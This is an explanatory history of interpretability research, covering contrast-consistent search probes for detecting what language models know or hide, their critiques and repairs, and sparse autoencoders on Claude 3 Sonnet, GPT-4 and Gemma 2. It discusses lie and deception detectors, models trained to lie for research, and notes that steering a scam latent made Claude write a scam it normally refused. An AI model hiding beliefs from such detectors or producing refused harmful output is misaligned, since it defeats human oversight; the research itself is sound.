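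Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so CCS has to search for a direction that separates the texts like this. It trains a linear probe that turns the activations for a text x into a number p(x) between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

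The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second measures confidence and is small when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability near zero.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the first term is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the second is 0.1² = 0.01, for a loss of 0.01. If it gives 0.5 to both, the first term is zero, but the second is 0.5² = 0.25. Without this second term, the confidence term, a probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to every text. A probe that gives 0.9 to both texts is inconsistent and has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

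To answer a question, CCS averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) and predicts "yes" if the result is above 0.5. But the loss is 0.01 whether the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" or the reverse, so a probe that gets every answer wrong scores as well as one that gets them all right. Burns and colleagues sketched a way to choose the direction without labels, but in their experiments they used whichever direction was more accurate on the test set, so the evaluation used labels to that extent.

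### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The baseline was zero-shot answering, in which the model picks the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, without seeing any examples. They calibrated this baseline so that it chose each answer half the time, which raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. They also trained a probe on labelled answers to estimate the best result a probe could reach. The averages exclude the model T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

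The table gives accuracy in per cent. It includes a simpler unsupervised method from the same paper, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between the two halves of each pair vary most.

| Model | Zero-shot, calibrated | CCS | PCA on the pairs | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
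| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much with prompt wording. Without T5, the average gain would have been less than two points.

The experiment closest to the purpose of CCS put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to make the model more likely to answer wrongly. This had little effect on five of the six models. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the best evidence that CCS could recover knowledge missing from a model's output, but it came from a single model. Burns and colleagues noted that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the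 prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy simply because it was unusual.

A CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, so CCS was not merely learning features specific to each dataset.

Burns and colleagues described their results as an initial step and listed several limitations. CCS can work only if a model is able to judge whether a text is true and does so as it reads, and they did not know when that happens. They had not tested CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test. They also asked in what sense CCS was finding "truth", since they had shown only that it found a direction with high accuracy.

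### Criticism from March to August 2023

R. Huben raised doubts in a forum post the same month the paper appeared. Huben suggested that because language models can play many characters, they may contain many features that look like truth. Three months later, in March 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* provided the first new experimental evidence. Roger still considered the research direction promising but thought people had got "a bit carried away" with the results.

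He re-ran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. CCS found one probe that worked across datasets, but untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. One reason is that the evaluation lets a probe reverse all its answers if it scores below 50%. The proper baseline for CCS was therefore a random probe, which the original paper had not tested.

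Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, with each new probe forced to be at right angles to all the earlier ones so that it could not reuse their directions. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. In arguing for CCS, Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could check each one to find the model's own beliefs. Finding 20 good candidates, which could also be combined, made that check look much harder.

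The probes were often inconsistent on new examples. Their loss on test data was sometimes higher than 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that gives 0.4 to every text. Accuracy on GPT-J also dropped sharply in some cases when Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer. Using activations from eight layers earlier reduced the problem.

Collin Burns replied point by point in the comments. He agreed with most of the findings, including the need for a random baseline, and acknowledged that a figure in the paper showed training data without being labeled as such. He disagreed about what the results meant. He considered going from 75% to 95% accuracy a large improvement over random probes, because it removes four-fifths of the errors. He also argued that 20 probes need not mean 20 features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can pass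 between them, and the resulting probes may all give the same answers.

One of Roger's own results supported this reading. When he removed the single direction from the average false text to the average true one, CCS and supervised probes both fell to chance accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Settling the question required a search for low-loss probes that gave different answers, which Roger's experiments had not included.

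In May 2023 the AI safety researcher Scott Emmons argued in a forum post that CCS worked mostly because of its contrast pairs. Researchers he had talked to credited its loss function, but results in the original paper showed that PCA on the same pairs did almost as well without it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) later reported much the same from new experiments.

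Emmons added a piece of algebra, which he credited to Nora Belrose, that makes the similarity less surprising. Let a and b be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

variance of (a − b) = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

PCA finds the direction that maximizes this variance. The first two terms grow when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and the last grows when a and b have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favors roughly the same properties as the CCS loss. Its success shows that the CCS loss was unnecessary, but consistency may still have mattered.

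At the end of June, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, criticised both CCS and a supervised method by Azaria and Mitchell. They reported that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". In their forum summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they say they used LLaMA 30b, a model that only predicts the next word. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth, an argument that would hold however well CCS performed on benchmarks. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2024.

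Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang tried to fix these weaknesses in the next study, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, which they presented at an ICML conference workshop in 2023. They investigated why CCS did poorly on autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time and now power chatbots. They built on work by Belrose and Mallen to improve its accuracy on these models, and used the logic of "and" statements to decide, without labels, which direction corresponds to "true". They also added a baseline that reads the model's answer from an earlier layer, to show more clearly where CCS was worth using.

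In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (5 August 2023), Angsten and Hays questioned whether the method was truly unsupervised. In every original experiment, half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", and arranging that requires labels. They showed that CCS can fail on unbalanced data. The cat example suggests why. If the correct answer to every question were "yes", all the "Yes" texts would be true, and subtracting their average would remove whatever marks them as true along with the effect of the word "Yes".

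### The proof by Farquhar and colleagues

The most complete criticism came in December 2023 from six researchers, five of them at Google DeepMind. Farquhar and colleagues challenged the assumption that few features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss by proving that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly.

Any such property can be written as a function h that equals 1 for questions that have it and 0 for those that do not. For a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, the consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and its final answer to each question is h.

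The table applies the proof to four questions, with "mentions an animal" as the property. Each pair of numbers gives p(x+) and then p(x−).

| Question | Right answer | Mentions an animal | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats birds? | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

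Both probes have a loss of zero on every question. The truth probe answers all four correctly. The animal probe answers "yes" to both questions about cats and "no" to both about Paris, so it gets two right, as many as expected from guessing. The loss doesn't distinguish the probes because it only compares the two halves of the same question. It doesn't measure whether answers to different questions are consistent, so a probe isn't penalized for answering that cats are both mammals and birds.

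A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It considers any probe and any other way of dividing the questions into "yes" and "no". Replacing each probability p with 1 − p wherever the probe disagrees with that division makes the probe give the chosen answers without changing the loss. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem needs a small correction to the confidence term, which originally rewarded probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

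The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe may be unable to express "mentions an animal" in the required form, and training may favour some directions over others. Still, the proof removes the theoretical reason to expect that a low loss indicates knowledge, so the case for CCS then had to rest on experiments.

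### Planted words, Alice's opinion and the wording of prompts

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features CCS finds in practice. They used three of the original datasets and three models: T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starts in each setting and compared them with PCA, k-means clustering, random probes and supervised probes.

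In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla with normal prompts, the unsupervised methods usually identified whether a review was positive. With the added words, their accuracy fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts instead. CCS gave mixed results, but many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

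Real datasets do not contain random words like these, so the next experiment used more natural text. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and reported whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The team chose her opinion at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and mostly ignored the review. However, the paper acknowledges that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than representing her opinion as such.

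A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer.

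The team also tried three reasonable wordings of a prompt for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with the plainest wording but improved when the prompt told the model to take each question literally or attributed the answers to a careful professor. If the methods were detecting what the model knows, these changes should have made little difference. The loss also provides no basis for preferring one wording to another.

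Some results were less clear. On the topic dataset, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still found the right answers with the added words. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected by distractions, and Farquhar and colleagues had to state Alice's opinion five times to get a clear effect. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages CCS, because Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, while Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs. But choosing by loss helps little, since the theorems show that a distracting feature can have the lowest possible loss.

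These experiments also answer the question left open between Burns and Roger. The planted words and opinions produced probes that disagreed with the truth probe on about half the questions, so the probes cannot all be detecting the same feature. Supervised probes worked well throughout, which shows that the activations still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent.

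### Replies and changes of mind

The team opened a forum discussion of the paper on 18 December 2023. The moderator who promoted the discussion wrote that people had often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment research. The moderator also reported knowing of dozens of people who had wanted to start work in the area.

One reader thought the banana result should have been impossible. A probe that responds only to "banana" gives the same probability to both halves of a pair, because both contain the word. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 2, and a probability of 0 gives a loss of 1, both far above the minimum. One of the researchers explained that the probe had learned a combination of answer and word. It gave a high probability to texts with the positive answer and "banana", and to texts with the negative answer and "shed". Normalisation removes the difference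 between the two answers but leaves this combination in place.

The reader was still surprised, because the explanation requires the model to represent the combination of two features along its own direction. If models did that for every pair of features, it would contradict much of what researchers had seen in other probing experiments. The researcher said he did not expect models to always do this and called the wider idea speculation. The team had images supporting it but did not include them in the paper. The experimental result does not depend on the explanation, but how often real datasets cause the same failure probably depends on it.

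Another commenter objected to testing Chinchilla at all, arguing that a model trained only to predict human text imitates many writers and has no beliefs of its own to discover. Such beliefs might appear only after training to behave as one consistent assistant. The instruction-trained T5 was harder to distract, which fits this view, although repeating Alice's opinion enough times distracted that model as well.

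The DeepMind team began as enthusiasts and spent a long time trying to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS found with what a model said. After that experience, five of them polled themselves and put the chance that CCS would not directly help with aligning AI at over 95%. For similar unsupervised methods, they put it at 70%. This was the first clear public change of course, twelve months after the original paper.

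The DeepMind team also reported that they had tried to show CCS picking up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political position, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of them were still 90 to 95% confident that CCS could find the beliefs of other characters, and one was 75% confident. Burns commented on drafts of the paper, but the two groups still disagreed. The DeepMind team saw no evidence that any of the features CCS had found was the model's own knowledge, rather than the views of some character who usually agrees with human labels.

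### Repairs from 2023 to 2025

Other researchers kept trying to improve the method. Fry and colleagues replaced the loss with one based on the midpoint of each pair and the distance between its halves in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop paper. One setting gave almost the same probe as CCS, and there was tentative evidence that another was more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probabilities in this work clustered around 0.5 even when accuracy improved, which makes it hard to interpret them as a model's degree of belief.

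In July 2024, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* addressed the problem that Farquhar and colleagues had exposed. Normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the two halves, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. The paper proposed normalising within clusters of similar texts. In the banana experiment, normalising the banana and shed prompts separately would remove the unwanted combination. But truth is also a combination, of the right answer to a question and the answer given in the text. If the clusters happened to separate questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no", the same procedure would remove truth. A researcher without labels cannot easily check whether the procedure has removed the unwanted combination or truth.

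The most informative repair, in Schouten and Bloem's *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), showed that the original loss had worked mainly because of its confidence term. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with one term of the loss removed at a time. With only the confidence term, which the inventors of CCS had added to prevent a trivial solution, accuracy on five datasets was between 81% and 100%, close to that of the full method. With only the consistency term, which gave the method its name, accuracy was between 60% and 70%.

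Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. In a direction with almost no variation, every text gets a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities for each pair add up to about one but are uninformative. Schouten and Bloem therefore measured consistency relative to how much the scores vary. This gave them a problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Their method was about as accurate as CCS. The solution also shows when a dataset contains several contrasting features instead of one, as was the case where CCS had been unreliable.

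This makes CCS easier to understand and more stable, but it does not overcome Farquhar and colleagues' objection. If CCS works because truth is a prominent feature, it can still pick out a more prominent feature instead.

### Labels, easier questions and the tests of 2026

Some researchers responded by bringing labels back, and by late 2023 several groups were training supervised probes for truth. The DeepMind researchers thought supervision was a good place to start wherever people could provide it. In a related approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, researchers train a probe on easy questions that people can label and hope it also works on hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), published in the same month as the DeepMind paper, tested supervised and unsupervised probes in this way.

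Also in December, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, questioned a common interpretation of all such probes. Some researchers had concluded that a model was "lying" when its output disagreed with a probe that was right. Liu and colleagues asked whether the disagreement could have other causes. Their question applies equally to supervised probes and CCS.

In a July 2024 talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Vikrant Varma of the DeepMind team asked how to go beyond consistency. He suggested studying a model's internal mechanisms to see whether it stores its own knowledge differently from the views of characters it can imitate.

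In 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, published the broadest later test in a post known as *3 challenges and 2 hopes*. They compared CCS with random probes, PCA, easy-to-hard probes, supervised probes and several ways of prompting the model for an answer. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and chose datasets that resemble the situations in which people would need such methods.

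One challenge was that some features were more prominent than truth. Accuracy fell when the researchers added signs of agreement with the user to mathematics problems, whereas changing the tense of a sentence did little harm. On a set of political claims, most methods picked up political leaning instead of factual accuracy, even though the researchers had prompted for accuracy. Unlike the banana experiment, this test used no planted word.

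Unbalanced data caused less trouble than Angsten and Hays's result might suggest, at least on the mathematics problems. Several methods did as well when almost none of the training solutions were correct as when half were. On a more realistic task, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data and often did worse with unbalanced data.

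The third challenge was questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, hoping that the methods would be less confident about the opinions. Many were at least as confident about the opinions. Some had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, and one prompting method marked every liberal answer as correct.

Combining several probes sometimes helped, as did combining CCS with labels on easy questions. But no method handled all three challenges reliably, not even the easy-to-hard probes that had looked like an alternative. Canavan and colleagues warned that these failures could go unnoticed, because people would use unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

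### Who still uses CCS

This group had come to treat CCS as one of several methods to compare, alongside the random and PCA baselines that critics had called for in 2023. Others still treat it as a way to read a model's beliefs. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal presented *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, which describes CCS as especially suitable for alignment research. It mentions the DeepMind paper only briefly, as a critique of the method's reliability.

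Sadiekh and colleagues trained CCS probes in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as a stereotype about women as leaders and a statement contradicting it. They then measured whether the probes treated the two statements as opposites. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the product of the probabilities the probe gives the two statements when each ends in "Yes", plus the same product for "No". If the probe accepts both statements, with "Yes" probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 and "No" probabilities of 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. In an example where it clearly accepts only one, the index is about 0.20.

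As a control, the researchers took the pairs of statements that differed only by the word "not" and replaced that word with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had previously separated the statements well, so those probes were not just reacting to an extra word. But the control does not rule out the problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified, because the new measures check consistency, and many features other than belief are consistent. For example, a probe that tracks whether a statement sounds offensive could also treat the two halves of a pair as opposites, whatever the model "believes".

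Researchers have only partly changed how they use CCS. The DeepMind team gave up on it as a deception detector, and Emmons recommended starting from PCA on contrast pairs instead. Schouten and Bloem kept the contrast pairs but replaced the training procedure. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the dozens of people who wanted to work on CCS dropped the idea, or how many projects ended without a publication.

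Contrast pairs have stayed in use more than the loss has, and researchers are still interested in the original goal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studied whether directions associated with truth carry over to logically transformed statements and to question answering. In its work on lie detection, Anthropic argues that a reliable detector would help with many kinds of oversight by making it harder for a model to hide things, although a model can conceal a lot without saying anything false. Anthropic describes earlier test results as discouraging.

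Burns and colleagues listed the lack of a good test for lying as a limitation in 2022, and progress on it has been slow. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute found in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for research purposes did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. This makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. The researchers built 13 models with better evidence of a hidden belief. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these than on models that lied only because a prompt told them to.

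## The rise of sparse autoencoders, 2023 to mid-2024

Contrast-consistent search looked for a single direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers who developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) wanted to find a direction for every concept a model uses, without choosing the concepts in advance.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Neurons are the individual units of a network, and each contributes one number to the activations. Some have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns very little from seeing that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English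 dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, assuming that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network uses these extra directions, one active concept looks like weak activity in others. This does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input.

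Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each of its neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. The network can remove this noise by subtracting a small constant and setting negative values to zero.

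The experiment showed that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to build networks without superposition but gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained why with a network that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different right answer. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network gets A right and guesses among three words otherwise, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron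 responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team decided to train networks normally and separate the concepts afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The idea comes from dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field used in the 1990s to model how the brain's visual system represents images. Each dictionary item, or latent, has a direction, which is a list of numbers, one for each activation. Most early papers call latents "features", but this blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and the concepts the model is supposed to contain.

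The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each latent, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The results form a code, most of whose values should be zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its value in the code and adds up the products to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

loss = (distance between activations and reconstruction)² + λ × sum of the values in the code

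The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many latents or large values. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them.

Suppose a model has only two activations and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for French text and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. A French contract produces the activations (3, 4). If the encoder's weights for the three latents are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no added constants, the weighted sums are −1, −2 and 5. The encoder sets negative sums to zero, so the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the activations perfectly from one latent.

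The code (3, 4, 0), which uses the legal and French latents separately, would reconstruct the activations equally well. But if λ is 0.2, its penalty is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, compared with 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. The penalty also causes an unwanted effect called shrinkage. Lowering the single latent's value from 5 to 4.9 adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.02, so the SAE learns to underestimate the value.

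Researchers mostly judged SAEs by four kinds of score. Sparsity is the average number of latents active at once. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The third score is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. The fourth is an interpretability rating, in which a person or a language model tries to describe what a latent responds to.

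### First results on small models, September and October 2023

The first of the papers that built confidence in SAEs was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), by a small group with ties to the non-profit EleutherAI. It followed up an interim report by Lee Sharkey and others. The group trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. To rate a latent, they showed GPT-4 passages that activated it strongly and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

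On average, latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. Their advantage was large in early layers but shrank in later ones. By layer 4 one of the older methods did about as well, and in the final layer the latents had little advantage. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

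Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect what a model does. They used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to predict that person's name. They then edited the model's activations so that its predictions matched those for the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob. This took fewer edits with SAE latents than with principal components, which was evidence that SAEs can locate a behaviour precisely, but only on one simple, well-studied task.

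The paper also reported that replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so the reconstruction had lost a lot of the information the model uses to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues still hoped that the work was a step towards what they called the ambitious dream of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model won't do anything dangerous.

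In a paper published on 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. Their most detailed example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron had the same function. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting values, contained a very similar latent. The team acknowledged choosing this and the other detailed examples because they were easy to analyse.

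For a fairer sample, one author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric gave points for confident, specific and consistent interpretations, and the team considered a score above 8 good. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that he could not guess what the typical neuron represented. Latents also did better in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each latent or neuron to pick out the words it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

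These ratings would be misleading if an SAE could find equally sensible patterns in any network that reads text. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on it. Many of the resulting latents responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had created real structure in the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) challenged the use of automated ratings as evidence of such structure.

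Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) was open about how little its researchers could verify. They had looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". The main SAE preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, a figure they advised readers to take "with a significant grain of salt". They also took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description. Anthropic was more confident in its public summary the next day, writing that the work "provides a path to breaking down complex neural networks" into understandable parts.

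The claim that SAEs find interpretable parts of a language model dates from September 2023, or somewhat earlier if the interim report counts. Neither paper tested whether those parts were useful for anything besides interpretation.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge, May 2024

After October 2023, the main doubt was whether the method would work on a commercial chatbot, which is far more complex than a one-layer model. Anthropic's interpretability team made this a major priority, and by the following spring the team's co-authors included Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the September paper. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time.

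"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

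The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. To test its effect, they fixed its value at ten times the highest level they had seen, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other latents also had effects that matched their descriptions:

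- Raising one that responded to errors in code made the model invent an error message for a program that had no bug.
- Lowering the same latent made it give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.
- Raising one for scam emails made it write a scam that it normally refused to write.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a description of what activates a latent, because they show that the latent can change what the model does. They don't show how the model uses the latent at normal activation levels. To test the broader claim about interpretability, Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate 100 randomly chosen latents and 100 neurons, and the latents were clearly easier to explain. They could measure whether a concept was present when its latent was active, but found it much harder to measure how often the latent was inactive when the concept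 was present.

The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The team thought the model might have orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

The team also made a limited comparison with a simpler method of finding directions for concepts. For a few concepts, they subtracted the model's average activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, using the same handful of examples that had helped them find each concept's latent. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases adding them to the activations failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. But such methods are usually given more data. Templeton and colleagues wrote that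 it "remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice" and that they had not rigorously compared latents with other ways of steering a model.

In the introduction, the team called the safety research "very preliminary" and warned against reading too much into latents for deception or power-seeking, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. They explained in the limitations section, under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", that their training objective was only a proxy for interpretability. A version posted in May 2026 adds an abstract, in which they said more bluntly that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether latents faithfully capture a model's computations.

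Readers outside the field mostly noticed the success. On the day of publication, the software developer Simon Willison wrote about "big advances" in his blog post *Scaling Monosemanticity* and said that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". The SAEs contained millions of working latents, but the evidence that a typical one was understandable came from small random samples. United Nations University's undated blog post *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* called the research "a significant step forward" in demystifying AI. Neither description is unreasonable, but the doubts about evaluation matter more for judging whether the method worked.

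### GPT-4 and Gemma 2, June to August 2024

OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly. With TopK and two other changes to training, only 7% of the latents were dead. Reconstruction error fell predictably as the team used more latents and computing power, so they could expect larger SAEs to do better on this measure.

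Gao and colleagues did not consider better reconstruction the goal, so they devised other tests. One used 61 sets of yes-or-no questions about text, on topics such as sentiment and language, and looked for the latent that best predicted the answers in each set. Another switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2, an older model, and measured how many possible next words this affected. The effective share was 10 to 14%, compared with about 60% when a single activation was switched off. Larger SAEs generally did better on these tests. But the tests compared latents with single activations, a weaker baseline than a linear probe, which can use all the activations together. They also acknowledged that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

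In August 2024, Google DeepMind publicly released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The SAEs covered every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a larger one. They used JumpReLU, a rule that sets a latent's value to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

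Spending on this scale is good evidence of confidence, but Lieberum and colleagues described SAEs cautiously. They called them "still an immature technique" and reported no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Their main evaluation compared sparsity with reconstruction and with the model's ability to predict text. They listed how to apply SAEs productively to real-world tasks as an open problem.

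### How scores could rise without showing that SAEs were useful

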